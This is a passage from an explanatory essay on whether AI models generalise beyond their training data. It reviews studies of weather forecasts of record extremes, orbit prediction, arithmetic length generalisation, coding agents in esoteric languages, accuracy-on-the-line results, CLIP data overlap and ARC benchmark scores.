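Blurring also makes a larger comparison harder to interpret. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares several AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based forecast that calculates the weather from equations of motion. It covers every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind beat the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid cell and time separately.

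Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over all weather in 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

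Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison is unfair. Training to minimise squared error makes each AI model's single forecast an estimate of the average of all possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of 36 °C and a 30 per cent chance of 41 °C. The average is 37.5 °C, so if 41 °C happens, the forecast is 3.5 degrees too low even though the model had the probabilities exactly right. This shortfall grows the further a record lies above the average, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues found can arise without a cap.

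To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles and the main European physics-based one on heat over land in 2022:

| | Physics-based ensemble | AI ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–21% |
| Records that occurred for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.94–0.97 |

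A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. Both AI ensembles still scored better than the corrected ensemble when forecasting the probability of a record three days ahead.

Zhang and colleagues expected ensembles to have the same trouble with records because their training data are the same, but this was wrong for heat in 2022. The result doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment, because both groups define a record locally. A temperature that breaks the record in Siberia may be ordinary further south, and the models may have learned from data there, as GraphCast learned from other regions for Dubai. The deleted cyclones were stronger than any left in the training data from anywhere in the tropics.

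The newer models have had mixed results on cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one AI ensemble, FGN, gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones in 2025. But position depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare. FGN and another AI ensemble still underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts up to several days ahead.

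Some of this error comes from the training data, because ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. A model could reproduce ERA5 perfectly and still be wrong about a cyclone's peak winds, which illustrates Armendariz's point that training rewards agreement with the data and not with the facts. Better data helped in this case. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a system that also learned from a dedicated cyclone database forecast intensity more accurately than specialised high-resolution physical models.

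### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A weather model that had learned the laws of physics should be able to forecast a storm stronger than any in its data. Planetary orbits are a simpler place to check whether networks learn such laws, since Newton's law of gravity is short and exact:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

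Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict forces, and searched for the formula that best described its answers.

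The formulas made no physical sense. For one sample of solar systems, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The other four samples each gave a different formula, and none of the five was Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb for particular tasks rather than a general law.

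The force test may have been harder than it looks. The path of a light planet hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Positions alone may therefore not be enough to work out the force, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas omit the distance r, which the transformer could have worked out from the positions.

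In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The transformer had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and its internal map of space was still rough at the end of training. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces.

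Liu and colleagues made three changes in a simplified version of the task. They entered positions as ordinary numbers, added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well.

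Two positions are enough to predict the next one under Newton's law, because they give the planet's location and speed, and the location determines the force. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to the orbit, so it has to use something like the force instead.

This shows that the failure isn't inherent in transformers or in learning from finite data. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew the law. Networks with longer windows predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing the best predictor would have chosen one that fits ellipses. Every planet in their data orbited a sun of the same mass, which made the force easier to learn than in the original test. They suspect that the force-based network would do better on unfamiliar orbits, but they didn't test this.

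### Giving the model a better description of its inputs

Writing positions as numbers instead of bins gives the network the same facts in a different form. Aguilar and colleagues, whose network could continue a sine wave once it received the sine and cosine of each input, ran similar comparisons in chemistry, astronomy, genetics and medicine.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Plain inputs | Better description |
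|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a simulated chemical reaction | Two concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2 | At least one outside that range, up to 2 | 24.4% error | 0.0% error |
| Length of a planet's year | 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star | 481 planets further out | 79.0% error | 3.8% error |
| Whether a stretch of DNA codes for protein | Baker's yeast | Tuberculosis bacterium | 0.459 | 0.750 |
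| Whether a tissue image shows a tumour | Three hospitals | A different hospital | 0.754 | 0.984 |

The last two rows show the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The planets show how a better description works. By Kepler's third law, the length of a planet's year is proportional to the 3/2 power of its distance from the star, divided by the square root of the star's mass. If all three quantities are replaced by their logarithms, this curve becomes a flat plane, which a simple linear formula can extend as far as necessary. The fitted exponents were 1.493 and −0.493, compared with the true values of 1.5 and −0.5. (Astronomers often calculate a planet's distance from the length of its year using this same law, so part of the agreement was built into the data.)

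Besides a good description, the model needs an inductive bias that suits the task. When Aguilar and colleagues gave the logarithms to a neural network instead of a linear formula, its error on the distant planets was still 60.9 per cent. In the chemical reaction, the rate depends on the product of the two concentrations. A linear formula that received this product had no error, while a network that received it had an error of 16.9 per cent.

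The better description for DNA used facts about the genetic code. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters, and the groups that mean "stop" rarely occur in the middle of a gene. These facts hold across species, but the overall mix of letters varies widely. The tuberculosis bacterium has a very different mix from yeast and was the hardest of the five test organisms. The score rose from at most 0.606 to 0.960 on the malaria parasite, whose mix differs from yeast's in the other direction.

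The tissue images differed between hospitals mainly in their stains. On new images from the three training hospitals, the network scored about 0.998, so its drop to 0.754 elsewhere came from the change of hospital. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light removed most of the drop, but a much cruder adjustment of each image's colours worked equally well (0.987). Changing the colours at random lowered the score to 0.631. The improvement came from removing the difference between hospitals, which didn't require the right theory of dyes.

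Aguilar and colleagues also tested the limits of this approach on artificial functions that repeat in every input. Even with the correct description, the number of examples needed grew roughly as 4 to the power of the number of inputs, so eight inputs would require about 65,000 examples. A partly correct description could be worse than none. In a problem with four interacting inputs, describing only some of them correctly produced errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the plain inputs.

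### New materials and the effect of more data

These examples suggest that the obvious label for a test, such as "new species" or "new ocean", is a poor guide to how hard the test is. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li and colleagues (2025) checked this with more than 700 tests in which a model had to predict the properties of materials unlike those in its training data. For example, they withheld every compound that contains a certain chemical element, or every crystal with a certain type of symmetry.

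All of these tests are out of distribution by the usual standard, yet the models, including simple ones built from decision trees, did well on most of them. When Li and colleagues mapped the materials by the features that describe them, the withheld materials in most tests fell in regions that the training data covered well. A compound may contain an element the model has never seen and still resemble many known compounds in the ways that affect its properties. In those tests, the models were interpolating, although the tests were meant to measure extrapolation.

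The tests with poor results mostly involved materials outside the covered regions. In these tests, more training data or longer training helped only slightly and sometimes made the predictions worse. Averaging over all 700 tests would therefore overstate both how well the models generalise and how much they gain from more data.

The cyclone experiment is the reverse case. Its training data contained the low pressures but not the kind of storm, so the test would have counted as familiar if judged by pressure alone. In both studies, success depended on whether the training data included cases that worked in a similar way, even if they came from another ocean or contained other elements.

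Adding training data sometimes improves predictions outside the region the data cover. Adcock and colleagues' networks kept improving beyond the training range on the circuit problem, and they also improved on unfamiliar inputs for a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and for simulated fluid flow.

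## Tests in arithmetic, programming and long reasoning

Addition is a convenient test of whether a model has learned a rule, because every sum has one right answer and the method is the same however long the numbers are. Someone who can add twenty-digit numbers on paper can add thirty-digit ones by repeating the same steps. Researchers call this ability length generalisation.

### Adding numbers longer than any in training

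Barman and colleagues, who applied Kripke's argument to language models, also trained six of these models to add. Each model learned from 50,000 sums whose numbers had at most n digits, with n between 6 and 30 depending on the model. The researchers then tested it on new sums of the same lengths, on sums with numbers one or two digits longer, and on sums with numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted only if every digit was right. The results for four of the models were:

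| Model and longest numbers in training | Help with numbers | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | None | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
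| | Column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | Number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Without help, Llama went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when the numbers were a digit or two longer than those in its training data. GPT-2's failure on longer sums is weaker evidence, because it hadn't learned to add even at the trained lengths, where it got fewer than a third of the sums right.

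The three kinds of help changed how the models handled numbers. The column decoder is an extra component that writes the answer starting from the units digit, with direct access to the digits in each column. Number features add information about a number's value to the model's internal representation of the text. Column labels, which researchers call an Abacus scaffold, mark each digit's column.

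Column labels contain no information about carrying, yet they raised Qwen's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to about a third. They probably helped because adding requires matching units with units and tens with tens, and in a longer sum the digits stand in places where the model never had to match them before. Number features gave Qwen better accuracy than column labels at the trained lengths, but less than a third of the column labels' accuracy on the longest sums. A developer who tested only the trained lengths would therefore have chosen number features, which extrapolated worse.

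*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) summarises RASP-L, a theoretical framework about which tasks allow this kind of extrapolation. According to RASP-L, transformers generalise to longer inputs only if a method that works at every length needs less of the network's capacity than a shortcut tied to particular positions. This would explain why column labels help, since they make the general method easier to represent.

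Barman and colleagues tried three more remedies on a simpler task, deciding whether every number in a list is positive. Describing the right procedure in the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter model helped with short and medium lists but not long ones. They also trained small networks on lists of up to 40 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 100. These networks handled longer lists when trained to write down a running verdict after each number than when trained on the verdicts alone. The last remedy was a different formula for deciding which earlier tokens the network attends to. None of the six remedies removed the sudden drop in accuracy.

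These experiments show that a model's design affects how far it can extend a rule. They don't rule out a design that could extend addition much further, and Barman and colleagues accept that stronger positional cues, more training on intermediate steps, or tools might achieve this. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that earlier work on adding and multiplying long numbers made major advances with such changes but never achieved perfect length generalisation.

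### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

A model could fail on large numbers because it has learned the wrong rule, or because it makes mistakes applying the right one. Another of Barman and colleagues' experiments helps separate these explanations. They gave models 214 school mathematics problems and asked for a general formula for each. In one problem, a person collects *a* eggs a day, eats *b*, bakes with *c* and sells the rest for *d* dollars each, so her daily income is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. The model then had to apply its own formula to a new problem with the same structure.

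One model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the right formula for 191 of the problems. It applied the formula correctly to 181 of them when the numbers were ordinary, but to only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. In these errors the model had the right rule but got the calculation wrong, whereas in the quus example the learner's rule itself changes at large numbers. A calculator would have prevented many of these errors.

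The researchers also gave models an exact procedure for adding two numbers column by column, and asked them to record the state of the calculation after every step. With this procedure, Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of five-digit sums and 39 per cent of 35-digit sums right. At 35 digits it did worse without the procedure, scoring 26 per cent when it gave only the answer and 14 per cent when it planned its own steps.

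But Qwen mostly didn't follow the procedure. The carry it recorded was right in about 49 per cent of steps, which is what it would have scored by always writing the same digit. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a row of zeros as the result so far, then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the last state it had recorded. The model must have found most of its answers in some other way, so a model's written steps can be poor evidence of the rule it uses.

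The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools, and the researchers had switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the best current systems do arithmetic.

### The case for exact learning

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that errors like these come from the goal of training. Ordinary training aims for a low average loss over a distribution of inputs. Exact learning, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in the 1980s, requires the right answer on every input. A model can reach a very low average loss and still get some inputs wrong, even if its training distribution covers every possible input.

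Their example is a learner that sees pairs of 50-bit numbers, drawn at random, and must learn one of two rules. One rule answers 1 if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other answers 1 only if it is strictly larger. The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens about once in a quadrillion random pairs. If p is the probability that two candidate rules disagree on a random example, György and colleagues prove that with

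$$n < \frac{1}{2p}$$

examples, every learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify one of the two rules. In this case 1/(2p) is about 560 trillion.

With so few examples, there is at least a one-half chance that the two rules agree on all of them. If they do, the data look the same under both rules, so the learner can't do better than guess. Its failure rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least one half, so at least one of them must be a quarter or more.

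A learner with a built-in preference for "at least as large" would succeed if that were the true rule. György and colleagues show that standard fully connected networks have no such preference. Swapping the two numbers and reversing all the answers turns one rule into the other, and these networks treat the original and altered data the same way.

A learner needs far less data if someone who knows the rule chooses the examples. György and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier, a standard learning method, needs at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples to learn any linear rule on d bits, including both of these. For a pair of 50-bit numbers, that means 202 examples instead of hundreds of trillions. They warn that the same examples would probably not work for an ordinary neural network.

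The lower bound applies to a very strict standard, where a single wrong answer anywhere counts as failure. A learner that is wrong only about equal numbers would almost never make a mistake on random pairs. But people don't choose their questions at random, and "is 5 at least as large as 5?" is a natural one to ask. So average accuracy over the training distribution can hide an error that users often encounter.

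György and colleagues call exact learning "both essential and possible" for deductive reasoning, where clear rules determine the right answers, and they want developers to design training methods for it. They don't conclude that learned models must fail, but they agree that generalising to every new input is impossible where only data define the solution, as in image recognition.

### Writing formulas unlike those in training

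Voigt and colleagues tested a simple kind of programming in which they controlled all the training data. They listed about 7 million formulas in one variable, each with up to six operations such as addition, division and sine. A small transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a formula and had to write a formula that reproduced them all. The researchers could measure how far each test formula was from the training formulas, both by the shape of its graph and by how its operations were combined.

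Their first experiment changed the proportions of different formulas without changing the support. They trained one network on a sample that covered the widest range of graph shapes, and another on a "diverse" sample that covered graph shapes and structures together. The table shows how often each network's first attempt was right:

| Training sample | Test: varied shapes | Test: varied structures | Test: diverse |
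|---|---|---|---|
| Varied shapes | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Diverse | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

More diverse training data nearly doubled accuracy on the unfamiliar mixtures, from about 10 to 19 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the test of varied shapes.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained networks only on the central 80 per cent of the formulas and tested them on the rest. When the test formulas had unfamiliar graph shapes, accuracy was 13.1 per cent, the same as for new formulas from the central region. When the test formulas had unfamiliar structures, accuracy fell from 18.8 to 13.0 per cent.

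In the second result, the network still solved about two thirds as many problems outside the support as inside it. Voigt and colleagues take this result as clear evidence that transformers struggle to extrapolate to new structures. But the network trained on varied shapes lost a larger share of its accuracy when only the proportions changed, so leaving the support was not the most damaging change in this study. The formulas outside the support were also fairly familiar in one respect, since they used the same few operations.

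The networks had at most eight layers and wrote their formulas without any intermediate reasoning, so the low scores are weak evidence of what large models can do. The study is valuable for its comparisons, which nobody could make for a commercial model whose training data are secret.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

For large models, researchers have to look for tasks that are rare in public text. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses programming languages that people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 685,000 projects are labelled "Python", compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

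Sharma and Chopra gave five leading models 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In unfamiliar languages such as Brainfuck and Whitespace, no model solved more than 9 of the 80, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts with error messages in between. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The Brainfuck programs usually ran, but many did the wrong thing, while almost none of the Whitespace programs were valid.

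A follow-up a few months later had a very different result. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models work as agents, which could edit files and run programs as often as they liked before submitting up to three answers per problem. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, had also taken part in the original test:

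| Language | GPT-5.4, up to five attempts with error messages | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. They tested the result and reused the parts that worked. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64.

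Without being told to, the agents turned a task outside their experience into one they had practised a great deal, much as Netanyahu and colleagues turned an unfamiliar house size into a combination of familiar ones. The low scores in the original test therefore reflected how the models had to work as much as what they had learned.

Tools alone weren't enough, since Kimi K2.5 had the same access and averaged only 11.3 per cent. Written advice describing the winning strategy hardly helped weaker models either. Given working Python code for building such generators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

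### Random output

Armendariz's third premise is that a model draws its output at random. Developers can remove this randomness by always choosing the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Barman and colleagues did this in their addition tests. Each trained model then gave the same answer to a sum every time, but still got the long sums wrong.

Greedy decoding removes randomness from a model's output, which can raise or lower the error rate. Suppose a model gives a wrong date a probability of 60 per cent and the right date 40 per cent. If it samples from these probabilities, it is wrong 60 per cent of the time. With greedy decoding, it always picks the likelier date, so it is wrong every time. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would make it right every time.

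Random variation in a model's answers can be useful when the answers can be checked. In Voigt and colleagues' test on unfamiliar structures, a single attempt was right 13.0 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten random attempts was right 30.5 per cent of the time. A program could find the right one by running each formula on the 1,000 examples. This works only if each attempt has a reasonable chance of being right. Sharma and Chopra drew eight attempts at every Whitespace problem without tools, and none of the five models solved any.

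### Errors that build up over long answers

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. In the main stage of training, the earlier tokens come from genuine text, but in use many of them are the model's own. In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu describes how errors can then build up because the model treats its own output as evidence about the world.

Esanu illustrates this with an example from researchers at DeepMind. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The model learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in its data a prize follows every choice. When the model later picks a box itself, without information about where the prize is, it predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half. Similarly, a model that has just invented a court case might then discuss it as confidently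 as a real one.

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the convex-hull study in the first section, has turned the worry about accumulating errors into a formula. Suppose that each step of an answer has a probability e of going wrong, that the errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. The probability that an answer of n steps is right is then

$$(1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.01, this probability is about 37 per cent for n = 100 and about 1 in 23,000 for n = 1,000. It goes to zero as the answer gets longer, however small e is.

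The formula is correct under its assumptions, but a model that can notice and repair its errors doesn't satisfy them. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.001, and it completes 100 steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Success still declines with length, to about 37 per cent at 1,000 steps. A reliable test at the end also helps, by letting the model start over after a failure. If each attempt at a 100-step task has a 37 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The coding agents had both advantages, since they could run their programs, see what went wrong and try again.

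METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

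If a model with a one-hour horizon had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, as LeCun's formula assumes, it would complete an eight-hour task about once in 256 attempts. A year of doubling every four months would raise the horizon to eight hours, which under the formula requires the rate of uncorrected errors, e, to fall to about an eighth of its starting value. The formula may still describe how any one model's success declines with task length, but it treats e as fixed, so it can't show that future models will keep failing at long tasks.

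Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that writes Brainfuck can run its program to see whether it fails, but a model has no comparable way to check its judgement of an argument.

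## Whether more data and larger models remove the errors

Language models have improved with each generation, and many people expect larger models and more data to remove the remaining errors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks they won't. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he repeats an argument he says he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

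### Marcus and the even numbers

Marcus described his original experiment in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann. He trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, but showed them only even ones. The networks could repeat some even numbers they hadn't seen, but systematically failed on odd ones.

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the examples all fit both "repeat the number" and "repeat the number, but end with 0". The second rule turns 7 (111) into 6 (110). Ordinary training pushes this kind of network towards the second rule because it adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. The last input digit was always 0, so the connections from that digit never changed, while training rewarded the network for always making the last output digit 0.

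Training on a billion more even numbers wouldn't help, and neither would a much larger network of the same design. Including odd numbers in the training data would help, as would a design that handles every digit with the same connections.

In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus attributes such failures to the "localism" of training, which he says still affects today's networks. People, by contrast, can apply a rule to a word they have never seen, as in "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". He proposes combining networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to any input. In a February 2025 Fortune article, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, he argued that "pure scaling" had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn any skill a person can.

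A few months later Marcus extended the argument to models that reason at length before answering. He cited an Apple study in which Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, less than 80 per cent of the time with seven discs and hardly ever with eight. Seven discs take at least 127 moves and eight take at least 255. If errors built up at a constant rate per move, a success rate of 80 per cent would fall only to about 64 per cent, so something other than a constant error rate must explain the drop. But the puzzle was probably in the training data, since Marcus notes that code for solving it is freely available on the web. He also notes that many people fail at eight discs.

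### Two ways that scale could help

More data could help by covering more cases. If the training data includes sales of 400-square-metre houses, a house of that size is no longer outside the region the data covers. The essay *The Extrapolation Problem* accepts this but argues that it only hides the problem, because "adding data just widens" the region in which the model interpolates. On this view, an algorithm that can't extrapolate will never do so, however much data or computing power it has.

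People who expect more from scale think large networks also learn rules that hold beyond their training data. One reply to the essay suggests that a network trained on varied data learns good priors (expectations about which patterns are likely) that it can apply to new problems.

If success comes from wider coverage, it should disappear when researchers remove everything resembling the test from the training data. If larger models learn better rules, they should do better on distant inputs even when the training data include nothing near them. In the materials tests described earlier, more data helped only slightly outside the covered regions, which fits the coverage explanation.

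The essay proposes the stricter test of training a model only on text from 1930 or earlier and seeing whether it can design a transistor. The necessary physics already existed, so the model would have to work out the rest. The essay's author predicted that GPT models would be "forever incapable" of this.

### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence that ordinary progress carries over to unfamiliar data comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new images from its training distribution against its accuracy on images from a different distribution, such as satellite photographs from later years.

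In many cases the points lay close to a line, though in theory they could have scattered widely. For 1,060 models trained on a standard collection of small photographs and tested on a newer imitation of it, the line had an R² of 0.997. For the satellite images it was 0.984. The models were usually less accurate on the unfamiliar images, by an amount that could be predicted from their accuracy on the familiar ones.

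The straight line appears after a change of scale. Each accuracy is converted by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. Miller and colleagues explain it with a simplified case in which a model has to separate two round clouds of points. Suppose that the new distribution multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. When the points have many coordinates, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so that movement hardly matters. What remains is

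$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

With α/γ = 0.7, a model that gets 90 per cent right on familiar data gets about 82 per cent right on the new data, and one that gets 99 per cent right gets about 95. The better model makes far fewer errors on both, but its error rate rises about fivefold on the new data, while the weaker model's less than doubles.

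Miller and colleagues also trained models on between 1 and 80 per cent of one collection. With more data, accuracy rose on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the relationship between the two followed the same line. This supports the scale optimists' view that more data improves models, but more data of the same kind didn't remove the extra errors on unfamiliar images.

The pattern had exceptions. On tissue images from a new hospital, models that were 95 per cent accurate at the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent. When the researchers added random noise to photographs, R² was only 0.44, though it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the relationship,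 so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on data from elsewhere.

The regularity does not hold consistently for language models either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed models from two families, OLMo2 and OPT, through further training and tested them on several unfamiliar datasets. After controlling for accuracy on data like the training data, they found no general tendency for a model that did well on one unfamiliar dataset to do well on another. The relationship between two datasets could be positive or negative, depending on the model.

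### Did the training images already include the test?

Some models scored well above the line. CLIP, an OpenAI model, is good at recognising objects in sketches, a task that models trained on the standard ImageNet photographs do badly. But CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, where sketches are common.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP succeeds mainly because its training images resemble the test images. Similarity clearly mattered. A version of CLIP correctly classified 69 per cent of test sketches with near-duplicates in its training data, but only 35 per cent of those with no close match. The researchers then removed 8.3 million of the 201 million training images, so that no remaining image was more similar to a test sketch than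 the closest ImageNet photograph was. They retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest.

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Web images plus ImageNet | 50.2% |
| The same, without the images most like the test sketches | 44.8% |
| ImageNet only, for a model equally good on ordinary photographs | about 14% (expected) |

So close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the filter removed only images too close to a particular test sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that if it removed sketches of dogs, sketches of cats stayed in the training data. CLIP might have learned about sketches from the cats and about dogs from photographs, then combined the two.

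A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed all drawings and other renditions from the training data. At every scale tested, CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did significantly worse on renditions than models trained on equally large samples that included some. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to go beyond its data therefore seems to depend on having seen some examples of the new style, though not each object in that style.

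In one chemistry study, increasing model size did help outside the training data. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) compares models of 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters on molecules chosen to differ from the training set. When the test molecules differed in weight, the smallest model's loss was 5.9 times its loss on ordinary test molecules, and the largest model's was 2.8 times. For the molecules least like the training data, the ratio fell from 2.4 for the smallest model to 1.3 for the largest. The molecules that the models generated freely still resembled the training data, but training had rewarded that resemblance, so it isn't good evidence that the models couldn't generate different ones.

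### The ARC tests

The ARC tests were designed so that nobody could prepare for the individual problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind.

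ARC-AGI-3 replaced these puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number a human needs, and squares the ratio, so a model that uses twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the marks for that level (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Scores therefore rise more steeply than the underlying ability.

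The table covers results from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) to the latest from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The 70.3 per cent figure is ARC Prize's, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

| Date | Model or family | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
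| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 model scored below 5 per cent, a level the test's designers treat as noise. Eighteen months later, models solved nearly all the puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks fail on unfamiliar problems no matter how much developers scale them up.

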